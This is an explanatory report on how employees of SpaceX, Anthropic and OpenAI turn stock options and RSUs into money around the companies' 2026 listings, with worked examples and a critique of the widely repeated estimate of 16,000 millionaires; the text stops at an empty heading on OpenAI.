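# Employee stock windfalls from the SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI listings

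## How does stock in a private company become money for an employee?

Employees of young technology companies often receive part of their pay in stock. While the company is private, its shares do not trade on an exchange, so an employee who wants to sell has few buyers. After an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the public, the shares trade on an exchange such as Nasdaq. If the share price has risen a lot by then, employees who hold stock can become rich.

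In June 2026 SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company that Elon Musk runs, held what was then the largest IPO on record. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, broke that record in November. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has filed to list but has not yet done so. In January 2026 The New York Times reported an estimate by the research firm Sacra that the three listings could create more than 16,000 millionaires. Turning stock into money usually takes years, so what the estimate means for each person counted in it depends on how far along they are.

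### From grant to sale

Stock options become money in four steps: grant, vesting, exercise and sale. A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price, called the exercise price, which the company sets on the day it grants the option. A US company normally uses the appraised value of a share on that day, so a new option has no built-in gain and pays off only if the shares rise. Early recruits get lower exercise prices than later ones.

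In an invented example used here and below, an employee's company grants her 20,000 options at an exercise price of $3. That price is realistic. In *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, Cameron (2026) reported from the company's filings that Anthropic's staff held around 1.8 billion options at an average exercise price of $2.91.

She cannot use the options at once because they vest, which means she earns the right to keep them over time. On a common start-up schedule, a quarter of the grant vests after one year and the rest vests in equal monthly portions over the next three years. She would then have 5,000 vested options after one year, gain about 417 more each month, and have 15,000 after three years. If she resigned at that point, she would forfeit the other 5,000.

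Exercising an option means paying the exercise price to receive a share. Exercising her 15,000 vested options would cost her $45,000. While the company is private, she would be paying cash, and perhaps tax as well, for shares she may not be able to sell for years, so many employees wait. But many plans give departing staff only about three months to exercise vested options, so someone who quits before a listing may have to find the money quickly or lose the options. Once the shares trade freely, raising the cash is mostly no longer a problem, because a broker can sell a few of the shares the same day to cover the cost. At $83 a share, selling 543 shares would cover the $45,000.

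If the company lists at $83 three years after her grant, she gains $80 on each option, or $1.6 million before tax on all 20,000. She is then a paper millionaire, someone whose stock is worth at least $1 million at the current price but who has not sold it. (A centimillionaire has at least $100 million.) Of her $1.6 million, $1.2 million has vested, and the other $400,000 depends on her staying another year. She probably can't sell any of it on the first day of trading because of a restriction that comes with the IPO.

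### Restricted stock units and purchase plans

Some employees receive restricted stock units (RSUs) instead of options. An RSU is a promise to deliver a share once stated conditions are met, and the employee pays nothing for it. If the employee in our example had 20,000 RSUs instead of options, they would be worth $1.66 million at $83 a share. That is $60,000 more than her options, because there is no exercise price to subtract. Companies tend to switch from options to RSUs as they grow more valuable. An option with an exercise price of $60 is worth little if the share rises only to $65, and nothing if it drops to $55. An RSU is worth something as long as the share is.

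A restricted stock unit (RSU) in a private company often vests only after the employee has worked for a set time and the company has listed or been sold. The second condition exists because of tax. US law treats shares as pay when they are delivered, so if a private company delivered them, employees would owe tax on shares they could not sell. An employee may therefore work for a full four years and still own no shares until the IPO, when several years' worth vest together.

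In an employee stock purchase plan, staff buy shares at a discount using deductions from their own wages. US tax rules let a qualified plan take up to 15% off the price, which saves $12.45 on an $83 share. SpaceX has run a qualified plan, according to *More than 4,000 SpaceX Employees Have over $1 Million in Stock*, published by the National Center for Employee Ownership, a US non-profit. The discount is modest, and any large gain comes from holding the shares while the price climbs.

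### Selling before a listing

An employee who has exercised her options owns shares outright, but private companies commonly require shareholders to get the company's consent before selling, or keep the right to buy the shares first. Outsiders also know little about a private company's accounts until it publishes a prospectus, the document (Form S-1 in the United States) that it must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. SpaceX told investors on the cover of its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that no public market existed for its stock, and Anthropic said the same on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

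The main way round this is a tender offer, an organised sale in which staff of a private company may sell some shares at a set price to investors or to the company. The company decides who may take part and how much each person may sell. Suppose that a tender offer at $40 took place a year before the invented listing, and that the employee exercised 2,000 options and sold the shares. She would have made $74,000 before tax, in cash. The same 2,000 options would have carried a gain of $160,000 at $83, so in hindsight she gave up $86,000. At the time she had no assurance that the company would ever list. (The figures below assume that she sold nothing and still has all 20,000.)

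### What the IPO changes

In an IPO, the company mostly sells new shares and keeps the proceeds. SpaceX offered 555,555,555 shares at $135 each (SpaceX, *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering*, 2026). That came to $75 billion but only about 4% of the company, based on the 13.6 billion shares outstanding in December (Carter, *Spacex IPO Lockup Expiration Date*, 2026). Existing holders sometimes sell alongside the company, as some did at Anthropic, and keep the money from their own shares. Most employees have the same holdings after the IPO as before.

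After a listing, an employee with vested shares still has the same number of shares, but they make up a slightly smaller percentage of the company because it has issued new ones. Her shares now have a public price, and many more investors can buy them without needing anyone's permission. RSUs that vest only on a listing are an exception, because the IPO turns a promise of shares into actual shares.

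Employees usually can't sell their shares as soon as a company goes public because of a lock-up, an agreement that bars existing holders from selling for a set time after an IPO. The banks that run the offering ask for it because a rush of sellers in the first weeks could drive the price down. Lock-ups customarily last about six months, though some companies release the stock in stages, as SpaceX did. Under a full lock-up, the hypothetical employee can sell nothing on the first day. If her company let staff sell 10% of their vested holdings immediately, she could sell 1,500 shares and make $120,000 before tax, out of a headline figure of $1.6 million.

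Shares that an employee buys in the offering can be exempt from the lock-up. SpaceX had its banks reserve up to 5% of the offering for certain employees and people its executives named, and NCEO said these buyers could sell at any time. But they used their savings to buy at the IPO price, like other investors in the offering, so this was an investment opportunity and had little to do with pay.

### Why companies pay in stock, and who carries the risk

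A start-up that cannot match an established company's salaries can offer stock that may gain value as the company grows. Granting stock uses no cash, and it gives staff a reason to care about the share price and, through vesting, a reason to stay. It also reduces existing shareholders' percentage ownership. Employees bear most of the risk, and most start-ups never reach an IPO. An investor can limit the damage from one failure by spreading money over many companies, but an employee whose company fails may lose her salary and her stock in the same month.

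In *Meet the SpaceX employees who are set to become multimillionaires* (Fore, 2026), Jason Schloetzer, who teaches accounting at Georgetown University, compared stock with the way industrial employers used to pay skilled workers. Under pensions, profit-sharing and union-negotiated packages, employers carried much of the uncertainty themselves, while stock shifts more of it to the worker. Schloetzer saw nothing in SpaceX's filing to suggest a new model of ownership for manual workers, only the usual start-up pay at a company that builds rockets. Ruchir Shah, who runs the skilled-trades training company Skillcat, was more positive in the same article. He said good welders are as hard to find as software developers, so it made sense to give them equity. That explains why the workers could command stock, but it doesn't address Schloetzer's point about who loses when the price falls.

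Here is what a 30% fall, from $83 to $58.10, does to the invented employee. All figures are illustrative and before tax.

| Part of the grant | Options | Gain at $83 | Gain at $58.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole grant | 20,000 | $1,600,000 | $1,102,000 |
| Vested | 15,000 | $1,200,000 | $826,500 |
| Not yet vested | 5,000 | $400,000 | $275,500 |
| Free to sell on the first day, full lock-up | 0 | $0 | $0 |

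Her total drops by $498,000, or 31%, slightly more than the share price, because her $3 exercise price stays the same. Her vested portion alone is no longer worth $1 million. A colleague who joined late and holds 20,000 options with an exercise price of $60 loses the entire gain, which was $460,000 at the listing price. Nobody would use an option to buy a share for $60 when it sells for $58.10 on the exchange.

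SpaceX's share price has already fallen by more than the 30% assumed above. It reached its highest close, $211.39, on 16 June, and closed at $132.01 on 4 December, below the IPO price and, by Carter's figure, about 38% below the June high. Fore relayed The Wall Street Journal's account of Juan Hernandez, a former SpaceX welder who joined in 2015 at $28 an hour and whose shares were worth roughly $880,000 at $135 each. If he has kept them all, they were worth about $1.38 million at the June high and about $860,000 on 4 December.

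Share prices are also uncertain before a listing. Shortly before SpaceX's IPO, the investment research firm Morningstar valued the shares at roughly $63, less than half the IPO price.

### How much of the gain is new on the day?

Cameron wrote, citing model-based estimates, that Anthropic's debut had turned thousands of current and former employees into paper millionaires. Many of them had probably passed that mark earlier. Anthropic's last private funding round, in May 2026, valued the company at $965 billion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), compared with about $1.5 trillion at the IPO price. Nearly two thirds of the value therefore existed on paper six months before the Nasdaq listing. By this rough comparison, which ignores the change in the number of shares, anyone with more than about $1.55 million of stock at the IPO price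 already had $1 million of it in May. Cameron similarly wrote that the seven founders had likely become billionaires through private rounds the year before.

The invented employee's case is much the same. If investors paid $55 a share in the last private round before her company listed, her 20,000 options already carried a gain of $1.04 million, and the listing added $560,000. By then she had been earning the grant for three years. If she had sold shares in the tender offer, she would already have had some of the money in cash. Because her lock-up had just begun, she had no more money to spend on the evening of the listing than she had the day before.

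### Where the three listings stand

A company's valuation is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. That number can include only existing shares, or it can be fully diluted, which adds the shares that options and RSUs would create. Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation at $83 a share is fully diluted and implies about 18 billion shares. Cameron gave a lower valuation of $1.27 trillion at a higher price, the first day's close of $97.17, which implies a smaller count of about 13 billion shares. The diluted count is more useful for considering employees' stakes because it includes options they have not yet exercised.

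In early December 2026 the position was as follows.

- SpaceX listed on 12 June 2026 at $135 a share, a valuation of about $1.77 trillion (Fore, writing the day before, gave $1.75 trillion). The shares closed at $132.01 on 4 December.
- Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, a fully diluted valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record, as reported in CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).
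- OpenAI has not listed. It confirmed on 8 June 2026 that it had filed a draft prospectus confidentially, and it has since moved its plans to the first half of 2027, according to a Financial Times report of 1 December relayed in Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026).

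## Where did the estimate of 16,000 millionaires come from?

Erin Griffith and Lauren Hirsch reported the estimate in The New York Times in January 2026, when all three companies were private and none had published a prospectus. Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, described the estimate's basis only in general terms, as the companies' valuations, stock option practices, and numbers of current and former employees.

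Sacra counted people who earned stock through their work. According to the Brazilian business site NeoFeed, it did not assess investors' gains, so the 16,000 excludes venture capitalists and outsiders who bought shares in tender offers.

In January, SpaceX was interviewing banks, OpenAI had finished restructuring itself as a for-profit company, and Anthropic had hired a law firm to help it prepare to list, according to FutureParty's *2026 Is About To Get The Biggest IPOs Ever* (2026), a newsletter that summarised the Times article. FutureParty gave valuations of $800 billion for SpaceX and $500 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic was still negotiating a funding round that would value it at $350 billion. The three valuations totalled $1.65 trillion.

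Sacra did not say whether it used these prices or the higher ones that people expected at the listings. In February, the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026), in *SpaceX, OpenAI & Anthropic IPOs*, used target valuations of $1.5 trillion for SpaceX and $1 trillion for OpenAI, and a valuation of $380 billion for Anthropic. His total of about $2.9 trillion is roughly three quarters higher than the January total.

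### What Sacra did not publish

Sacra did not break the estimate down by company, so readers cannot tell whether it expected most of the millionaires to come from SpaceX, which had by far the most staff, or from the two AI companies, where the average stake was probably larger. It also did not say how it assumed the stock was spread among employees.

It is also unclear whom Sacra counted as a millionaire. If Sacra meant $1 million after tax, an employee taxed at an illustrative 40% would need a gain of about $1.67 million to qualify. It is similarly unclear whether Sacra counted unvested stock. After the 30% fall in the previous section, the hypothetical employee is still a millionaire only if her unvested options count.

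Past sales matter most at OpenAI. By the end of 2025, more than 600 of its current and former employees had sold nearly $7 billion of shares, according to AFP's *AI gold rush upends San Francisco housing market* (2026). That is about $11 million each on average, so many of them were millionaires before the company filed for an IPO. If Sacra assumed that they had kept all their stock, it overstated their holdings at the listing. If it allowed for the sales but still counted the sellers, its 16,000 included some people who were already millionaires.

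Andrew Benson, who founded the investment platform Hill.com, was more open about how he reached a later count of SpaceX millionaires. According to Statement's *SpaceX IPO Launches Thousands of Millionaires*, he explained his working in a post on X, using numbers that SpaceX had disclosed. Sacra, however, had no prospectus to work from in January.

An older, undated Sacra study suggests how the firm may have counted staff. In *What is the total headcount across all unicorns?*, Sacra's co-founder Jan-Erik Asplund estimated how many people worked at start-ups valued at more than $1 billion. He took employee counts from LinkedIn for a list of 1,102 companies and, for the 174 that had no count, estimated one from the staff numbers of similarly valued companies. If Sacra did something similar in January, it may have missed some of SpaceX's production workers, who are probably less likely than engineers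 to keep a LinkedIn profile. Former employees who still hold shares would be even harder to count, because a profile can show that someone once worked at SpaceX but not whether they kept their shares.

### What would 16,000 require?

Sacra's figure averages more than 5,300 millionaires per company across the three companies. By comparison, about 1,000 Google employees became paper millionaires when the company went public in 2004, according to People Matters, a human resources publication that cited The New York Times.

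The inputs Sacra named suggest that it counted each company's current employees and the former employees who still hold stock, multiplied that count by the share whose stock is worth at least $1 million, and added the results for the three companies. The figures below are a reconstruction of that calculation, not Sacra's own working.

Anthropic's headcount in January can be roughly estimated from a later breakdown by Benson, quoted by the economics writer Noah Smith in *AI people are very, very, very, very rich* (2026). Benson estimated that about 940 of the company's staff in November had joined by the end of 2024 and about 1,360 in 2025, so about 2,300 of them were already there in January. The true headcount was somewhat higher, because some people who were there in January will have left by November. The reconstruction uses assumed round numbers for the other two companies, 13,000 at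 SpaceX and 4,000 at OpenAI, which brings the total to 19,300.

If no former employees held stock, 83% of the people working at the three companies would have needed a stake of $1 million or more to reach 16,000 millionaires. Counting former employees who hold stock lowers that percentage, but their number is unknown, so the table shows three possibilities. The last column assumes that 90% of the people at OpenAI and Anthropic qualify and gives the share that SpaceX would then have to supply.

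| Former staff with stock, per 100 current staff | Total people | Share of all who must have $1 million | Share needed at SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19,300 | 83% | 79% |
| 25 | 24,125 | 66% | 55% |
| 50 | 28,950 | 55% | 38% |

For Anthropic, 90% is believable. Benson estimated that if the company were worth $2 trillion, the people it hired in 2025 would have an average of $70 million to $95 million each. Scaled down to the $350 billion valuation under discussion in January, that is about $12 million to $17 million. This scaling is crude because it ignores the new shares Anthropic has issued and any further stock it has granted these people. Some people may also have very little despite the high average. Still, the average was so far above $1 million that most of the staff probably had more than that.

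The evidence for OpenAI is weaker. The 600 sellers show that hundreds of people there had large stakes, but they provide little information about the thousands who had joined more recently or had not sold.

The required proportion of millionaires is hardest to believe for SpaceX. The company employs many production workers, and even long-serving employees did not always end up with $1 million in shares. Juan Hernandez, the former welder, had less than that even at the IPO price, which valued the company at more than twice what it was worth in January. The middle row of the table would require more than half of SpaceX's current and former staff to have had $1 million in shares at a much lower price. That proportion also looks high compared with the roughly 4,400 SpaceX millionaires that Hill.com counted in June.

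Sacra's estimate of 16,000 is hard to reach using January's private valuations and counting few former employees. Sacra could have reached it more easily by using expected listing prices or by counting many former employees.

### Why small changes in price can move the count a lot

A count of millionaires includes someone with $1 million of stock but not someone with $990,000. Hernandez has about 6,500 shares if he has kept them all, so he is a paper millionaire only when SpaceX trades above about $153.

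With options, the exercise price matters too. The invented employee, who has 20,000 options at $3, reaches $1 million when the shares hit $53. Her colleague who joined late has the same number of options at $60, so he needs a share price of $110. At the listing price of $83, only she should be counted, but multiplying the options by the share price would include them both.

The number of millionaires can depend even more on how evenly a company spreads its stock than on the stock's price. Suppose a company's 4,000 employees together hold $20 billion of stock. The table shows how many would be millionaires under three ways of dividing it.

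| How the $20 billion is divided | Individual stakes | After a 30% fall | At the starting price | After the price doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | $5 million each | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Half the staff hold 90% | 2,000 people with $9 million, 2,000 with $1 million | 2,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| A tenth of the staff hold 90% | 400 people with $45 million, 3,600 with about $556,000 | 400 | 400 | 4,000 |

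The employees' total wealth at the starting price is the same in every row, yet one company has ten times as many millionaires as another. Doubling the price creates no new millionaires where everyone already holds $5 million, but it creates 3,600 where a few people hold nearly everything, because most of the staff there held a little over half a million dollars before the increase.

Real companies don't fit the table exactly, but Anthropic was probably closest to the first row by January, and SpaceX may have had many people just below the line. A higher price would therefore have added few millionaires at Anthropic, because the count can't exceed the number of people there, but possibly thousands at SpaceX. Without Sacra's split between the companies, nobody can say how its total should have changed as prices rose.

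Anthropic's valuation rose from $350 billion in January to $1.5 trillion at its IPO. Leaving aside the new shares the company issued in between, an employee whose stake was worth about $233,000 in January had $1 million at the IPO price.

### How the number changed as others repeated it

The Times reported that the listings "could" create "more than" 16,000 millionaires. Soon afterwards, FutureParty wrote that they "would mint an estimated 16,000 new millionaires", which turned a possibility into a prediction. It did not repeat the assumptions about valuations and staff numbers on which Sacra had based the figure. The word "new" also obscured the fact that some people had already made millions by selling shares.

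Other retellings called the future millionaires shareholders, which includes the investors Sacra had left out, or said they would become rich overnight. The claim about overnight wealth is older than the estimate. Before an earlier group of San Francisco listings, the estate agent Herman Chan predicted "ten thousand millionaires overnight" even if only half of them went ahead, as Fortune (2019) reported. "Overnight" is a poor description, since employees earn their stock over years and lock-ups mostly prevent them from selling it on the day of the listing.

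AFP made a bigger change on 11 June, the day before SpaceX listed. It attributed to Sacra the claim that the IPOs of OpenAI and Anthropic alone could create more than 16,000 new millionaires, leaving out SpaceX but keeping the total the same. That total is about two and a half times the two companies' combined staff of about 6,300, based on the January headcounts used above. The mistake matters because the article was about San Francisco housing, and many SpaceX employees are based elsewhere.

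Something similar happened to Hill.com's rival figure of roughly 12,000 millionaires for all three companies. Quartz's *From soaring home prices to philanthropy and unexpected industries* reported the figure in June and noted that many of the SpaceX millionaires work near Hawthorne, in southern California. A month later, *Every tech IPO cycle promised to spread wealth around* (Lopopolo, 2026), also in Quartz, placed about 12,000 new millionaires almost entirely in San Francisco.

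The 16,000 figure also reappeared in June, alongside a new Sacra estimate for The New York Times that the three listings would create more than 20 billionaires among current and former employees. NeoFeed reported both numbers and still said the listings "could" create the millionaires. In July, the Ukrainian site Texty.org.ua wrote in *Три технологічні гіганти можуть подарувати світу понад 20 нових мільярдерів* (2026) that the listings "will" create more than 16,000 millionaires.

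By then the valuations behind the January estimate were out of date. SpaceX had listed at about $1.77 trillion. NeoFeed gave valuations of $852 billion for OpenAI, from a March funding round, and $965 billion for Anthropic, from a May round. Together the three companies were valued at about $3.6 trillion, more than double the January total of $1.65 trillion. Part of the increase came from newly issued shares, which did not make each existing share more valuable.

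Sacra had clearly used the new SpaceX price for some of its June work. Texty.org.ua reported that Sacra's head of research, Marcelo Ballvé, called the listing the equivalent of 17 Facebooks, and $1.77 trillion is 17 times the $104 billion at which Facebook listed in 2012. NeoFeed reported that Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, had a 0.07% stake worth $73 million at that listing, and that Sacra calculated the same percentage of SpaceX would be worth around $1.2 billion.

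The count of millionaires, however, was the same as in January. Sacra may have recalculated it and arrived at the same number, as it could have if it had used expected listing prices from the start, but it is at least as likely that the old figure was still in circulation. Neither NeoFeed nor Texty.org.ua mentioned a recalculation. Ballvé was still speaking publicly about the market in August, when Brophy and Carmichael (2026) wrote up a webinar in which he discussed the surge in very large technology IPOs and the listings still to come.

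Sacra also made its estimate before Anthropic's 2026 hiring. Benson estimates that the company hired about 3,000 people that year, more than it had employed when the year began. These hires would average $10 million to $20 million each if the company were worth $2 trillion, so many of them could be paper millionaires at the IPO price.

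## How did SpaceX staff earn and sell stock before the listing?

SpaceX staff received options and restricted stock units (RSUs), bought discounted shares through a purchase plan, and could take part of their pay in stock. About twice a year they could sell some of their shares in a tender offer, so some had already received a good deal of cash before the company listed in June 2026.

SpaceX split its common stock ten for one in February 2022 and five for one in May 2026, so one share from before the first split is now 50 shares. A split lowers the share price in proportion, so the total value of a holding stays the same. Prices and share numbers below are adjusted for both splits unless stated otherwise.

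### How staff earned stock

A former employee received options on joining, at annual reviews and on promotion, according to The Next Web's *Musk says he always wanted SpaceX staff to get rich*. SpaceX disclosed in its prospectus that some options vest over four years and others over six. On the six-year schedule, the first 20% vest at the end of the second year and the rest vest monthly. After three years, a hypothetical employee with 20,000 options would have 8,000 vested on that schedule, compared with 15,000 on the four-year schedule. Restricted stock units (RSUs) vest over four or five years.

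SpaceX staff earned their RSUs through service alone, whereas RSUs at many private companies also depend on a listing. Staff therefore received shares, and owed tax on them, while SpaceX was still private. About 17.1 million Class A shares vested this way between the end of March and 11 May 2026. SpaceX withheld about a quarter of them and paid the tax, roughly $460 million, in cash. It had moved a vesting date from May to April, which was expected to ease employees' worries about how much stock they would have to sell after the IPO, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Moves Up Vesting Schedule for Employee Shares Before IPO* (2026).

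Employees could also swap salary for RSUs. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, gave up $726,923 of her 2025 salary for 19,650 RSUs when the shares were worth $37 each. At the IPO price of $135, the RSUs would have been worth $2.65 million before tax.

Shotwell's long-term award for 2025 shows how much the choice between options and RSUs can matter. She could take $4 million of it as cash or RSUs vesting over five years, or as options vesting over six. She chose 324,325 options at $37, three times the number of RSUs that $4 million would have bought. The options are worth more than the RSUs only if the share price is above $55.50. At $135, her gain on the options is $31.8 million, while the RSUs would have been worth $14.6 million, though she must stay until November 2030 to earn all the options.

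The purchase plan is open to employees in the United States. Under the rules SpaceX set at the listing, employees put aside between 1% and 100% of their pay for six months, and the plan then buys shares for them. The price can be as low as 85% of the share price at the start or the end of the period, whichever is lower. If the share price rises during the period, the discount can be much larger than 15%. For example, if it rose from $42.40 to $105.32, as SpaceX's valuation of its shares did between October 2025 and the following spring, an employee might pay $36.04 a share. A yearly limit of $25,000 of stock, measured at the starting price, would cap her purchase at about 590 shares and her gain at about $41,000.

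SpaceX ran a second purchase plan, which offered no discount. Staff bought only 0.2 million shares through it in 2025, and the company cancelled it in April 2026.

### What was outstanding at the listing

On the day it listed, SpaceX registered the shares it owed under its employee plans. The table shows the outstanding options and RSUs from SpaceX's *Form S-8 Registration Statement* (2026). The table excludes 4,850 options from Swarm Technologies, which SpaceX bought in 2021.

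| Plan | Options (millions) | RSUs (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX 2015 plan | 83.5 | 29.5 |
| SpaceX 2024 plan | 33.6 | 58.5 |
| Plans inherited from xAI and X | 5.9 | 34.6 |
| Total | 123.0 | 122.7 |

SpaceX was moving from stock options to restricted stock units (RSUs) as it grew more valuable. Options make up about three quarters of the remaining awards under its older stock plan, and RSUs make up nearly two thirds under the newer one.

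At $135 a share, the RSUs were worth about $16.6 billion. The options carried a gain of roughly $13 billion, assuming an average exercise price of just under $30, which is estimated from the prospectus. These figures include some unvested stock but exclude the shares employees already owned outright, so they understate what staff had at the listing.

The prospectus gives a much larger number of options, about 492 million at the end of March. But 350 million of those belonged to Elon Musk, at an exercise price of about $8.40. His gain on them at the IPO price was about $44 billion, more than three times the gain on everyone else's options combined. Excluding his options also lowers the proportion that had vested at the end of 2025 from 80% to under 40%.

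### How the twice-yearly sales worked

Grush and Ludlow (2025) reported in *SpaceX sets $800 billion valuation, confirms 2026 IPO plans* that SpaceX held tender offers twice a year. Employees could sell vested shares, and former employees and some early investors could also take part. When SpaceX was the buyer, it accepted only shares the seller had held for more than six months. An employee with options therefore had to pay the exercise price more than six months before selling to the company.

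Outside investors often bought the stock, but SpaceX chose which ones could. TechCrunch's *Internal SpaceX documents show the sweet stock deals offered to investors* (2024) describes an internal document from May 2022 that listed a small group of approved buyers for about $750 million of stock. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz could buy almost $300 million, and Gigafund, whose co-founder Luke Nosek sat on SpaceX's board, could buy nearly $100 million. Most of the others also had ties to Musk or had publicly supported him.

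The sales later grew. In December 2025 SpaceX approved stock purchases of up to $2.56 billion by the company and new and existing investors, according to a shareholder letter that Reuters reviewed and GDN Online carried.

SpaceX announced one price for each sale, then used it as the exercise price for new options. Options granted in May 2025 had an exercise price of $37, the price in the December 2024 sale. For options granted in October 2025, it was $42.40, the price in the July sale. SpaceX based these exercise prices on outside appraisals, as US tax rules require.

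Employees received $70 a share in the May 2022 sale, more than the $27 per common share that buyers of new stock effectively paid that year. Those buyers paid $270 a share for preferred stock, whose holders are paid before common shareholders if the company is sold. SpaceX had just split its common stock ten for one but not its preferred stock, and each preferred share could be exchanged for ten common shares. TechCrunch thought the investors who paid $70 got a bargain, but its comparison with the $270 price is misleading because it sets one common share against a preferred share worth ten of them on exchange.

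The main disadvantage of common stock was that preferred shareholders would be paid first if SpaceX was sold. In 2022 they had first claim on $6.67 billion, so employees could have received nothing from a sale below that amount. Such a sale was unlikely because SpaceX was valued at more than $100 billion.

### What the shares sold for

The table lists the reported sales from October 2021 until the listing. *SpaceX employees are quietly selling shares at a $125 billion valuation* (Tan and Roof, 2022) gives the two earliest prices, and Gizmodo's *SpaceX Valuation Hits $140 Billion Following Recent Share Sale* gives the first two for 2023. The December 2023 price comes from Caproasia, and the December 2024 price from Zero G Talent, a space-industry jobs site. Grush and Ludlow reported both 2025 sales.

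| Sale | Price at the time | Price in present-day shares | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | $560 | $11.20 | about $100 billion |
| May 2022 | $70 | $14.00 | about $125 billion |
| Last sale before July 2023 | $77 | $15.40 | about $140 billion |
| July 2023 | $81 | $16.20 | about $150 billion |
| December 2023 | $97 | $19.40 | $180 billion |
| December 2024 | $185 | $37.00 | $350 billion |
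| July 2025 | $212 | $42.40 | $400 billion |
| December 2025 | $421 | $84.20 | about $800 billion |
| IPO, June 2026 | $135 | $135.00 | about $1.77 trillion |

The exercise prices of executives' options match the adjusted prices of most of these sales, which is good evidence that the figures are right. The table omits a mid-2024 sale, which TechCrunch relayed was expected to be priced at $108 to $110 a share, or about $22 per present-day share. The December 2024 valuation comes from a CNBC report relayed in All Global News' *SpaceX Stock Deals*.

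Between May 2022 and the IPO, SpaceX's valuation rose about 14-fold, but its share price rose less than tenfold because the company issued new shares, including those it used to buy xAI. Multiplying the value of an employee's 2022 holding by the growth in the company's valuation would therefore overstate her gain by almost half.

By May 2026 SpaceX valued its shares at $105.32, after the second split, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Holders Sign Off on 5-for-1 Stock Split Ahead of IPO* (2026). The company bought back a small number of shares at that price in the spring, but the December 2025 tender offer was the last big reported chance for staff to sell before the listing.

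### Staff who held and staff who sold

Employees could do well without an executive's grant, but they had to hold their shares for years. Juan Hernandez, the former welder, had shares worth about $880,000 at the IPO price. The same holding, about 6,500 shares, would have sold for $91,000 in May 2022, $276,000 in July 2025 and about $550,000 in December 2025.

Other employees kept much more. Gavin Petit had shares priced at $13.80 in 2012, about 28 cents in present-day terms, and kept more than 50,000 shares, worth at least $6.75 million at the IPO price. Trevor Hise had more than 100,000, worth at least $13.5 million.

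In 2025 SpaceX bought 14 million shares from current and former employees for $522 million, or about $37 each. At the IPO price, those shares would have been worth $1.9 billion, nearly $1.4 billion more than the sellers received. That difference covers only the shares that SpaceX itself bought that year.

Selling still made sense for many of them, since it reduced their risk and they had no date for a listing. Even in 2024, SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, said only that an IPO of Starlink, its satellite internet business, was more likely "in the years to come" (Fortune, 2025).

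### Could SpaceX take shares back?

Some employees could not count on selling their shares. In March 2024 TechCrunch, citing internal documents and former employees, reported that SpaceX had the right to buy back vested shares within six months of a worker leaving for any reason. If it had fired the worker for cause, it could pay $0 a share.

SpaceX could also bar current and former employees from tender offers if it decided that they had committed "an act of dishonesty against the company" or broken its written policies. Before the IPO, anyone barred had almost no other way to turn their shares into cash, and might already have paid thousands of dollars in tax on them. One former employee said that the terms kept people under the company's control even after they left, and that SpaceX pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it.

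Mary Russell, a lawyer who specialises in stock options, told TechCrunch that these terms were unusual in excluding people from a tender offer for misconduct and in letting a venture-backed start-up buy back vested shares from someone who had done nothing wrong. SpaceX did not respond to TechCrunch's requests for comment.

TechCrunch described no particular case in which SpaceX took back shares for nothing, so its report shows more about the company's power to do so than about how often it did. The threat alone could discourage people from speaking out. A ban from tender offers matters much less now that shareholders can sell on Nasdaq once their lock-ups end.

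### What happened to xAI staff?

SpaceX bought xAI, Musk's AI company and the owner of the social network X, on 2 February 2026. Each xAI share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share, or about 0.72 after the May split. SpaceX converted options at the same rate and raised their exercise prices in proportion. For example, someone with 1,000 xAI options at $10 would now have about 716 SpaceX options at $13.96, and exercising them all would still cost about $10,000. Unvested awards kept their vesting schedules.

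Staff with vested xAI options or RSUs could choose cash instead of SpaceX stock, at $75.46 per xAI share. That matched the value of 0.1433 of a SpaceX share at the company's valuation of $526.59 a share before the May split. By the IPO, the stock was worth $96.73, or 28% more than the cash. SpaceX paid current and former xAI employees about $2.4 billion for their shares as part of the merger, more than four times what it spent buying shares from SpaceX staff in 2025.

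In March 2023, X gave all its staff RSUs that would vest only if the company listed or changed ownership, a condition it dropped in 2025. When xAI took over X in March 2025, each X RSU became 2.776 xAI RSUs. After xAI's merger with SpaceX and the stock split, one original X RSU was equivalent to almost two SpaceX shares, worth about $269 at the IPO price.

More than a quarter of the RSUs outstanding when SpaceX listed came from the xAI and X plans. Some of the people the listing made rich had therefore worked for SpaceX for only four months.

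### Was the ownership unusually broad?

Musk has attributed the windfall to a long-held policy that everyone at SpaceX should share in its success. On *The Sean Hannity Show*, he said that "several thousand people who were working on the production line" had probably become millionaires, and that owning stock aligned employees' interests with the company's. His figure seems unlikely to be right, because it would mean that production workers make up most of the roughly 4,400 millionaires Hill.com estimated among all current and former staff, and engineers and managers usually receive larger grants.

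Jason Schloetzer, the Georgetown accounting professor who saw only ordinary start-up pay in SpaceX's filing, told Fore that many workers appeared to have bought their shares through the purchase plan with their own wages.

The company-wide totals do not fit that account well. Employees bought 6.3 million shares through the discounted plan in 2025, while 51 million RSUs vested and staff exercised 34 million options, so most of the stock came from grants. But these figures include xAI and X, and they do not separate welders from engineers. Two executives, Shotwell and Johnsen, together received about a fifth of all the options granted that year. The purchase plan could still have been the main way hourly workers got stock.

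Schloetzer's argument about risk is stronger. SpaceX can contribute to its employees' retirement plan, but it contributed nothing in 2025. A worker who also swapped salary for stock depended on SpaceX for her wages, her savings and much of her retirement. The policy Musk described spread ownership beyond the executives and brought large gains to people who joined early and stayed, but those people would have lost heavily if the company had failed.

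## How did OpenAI staff earn and sell their stakes?

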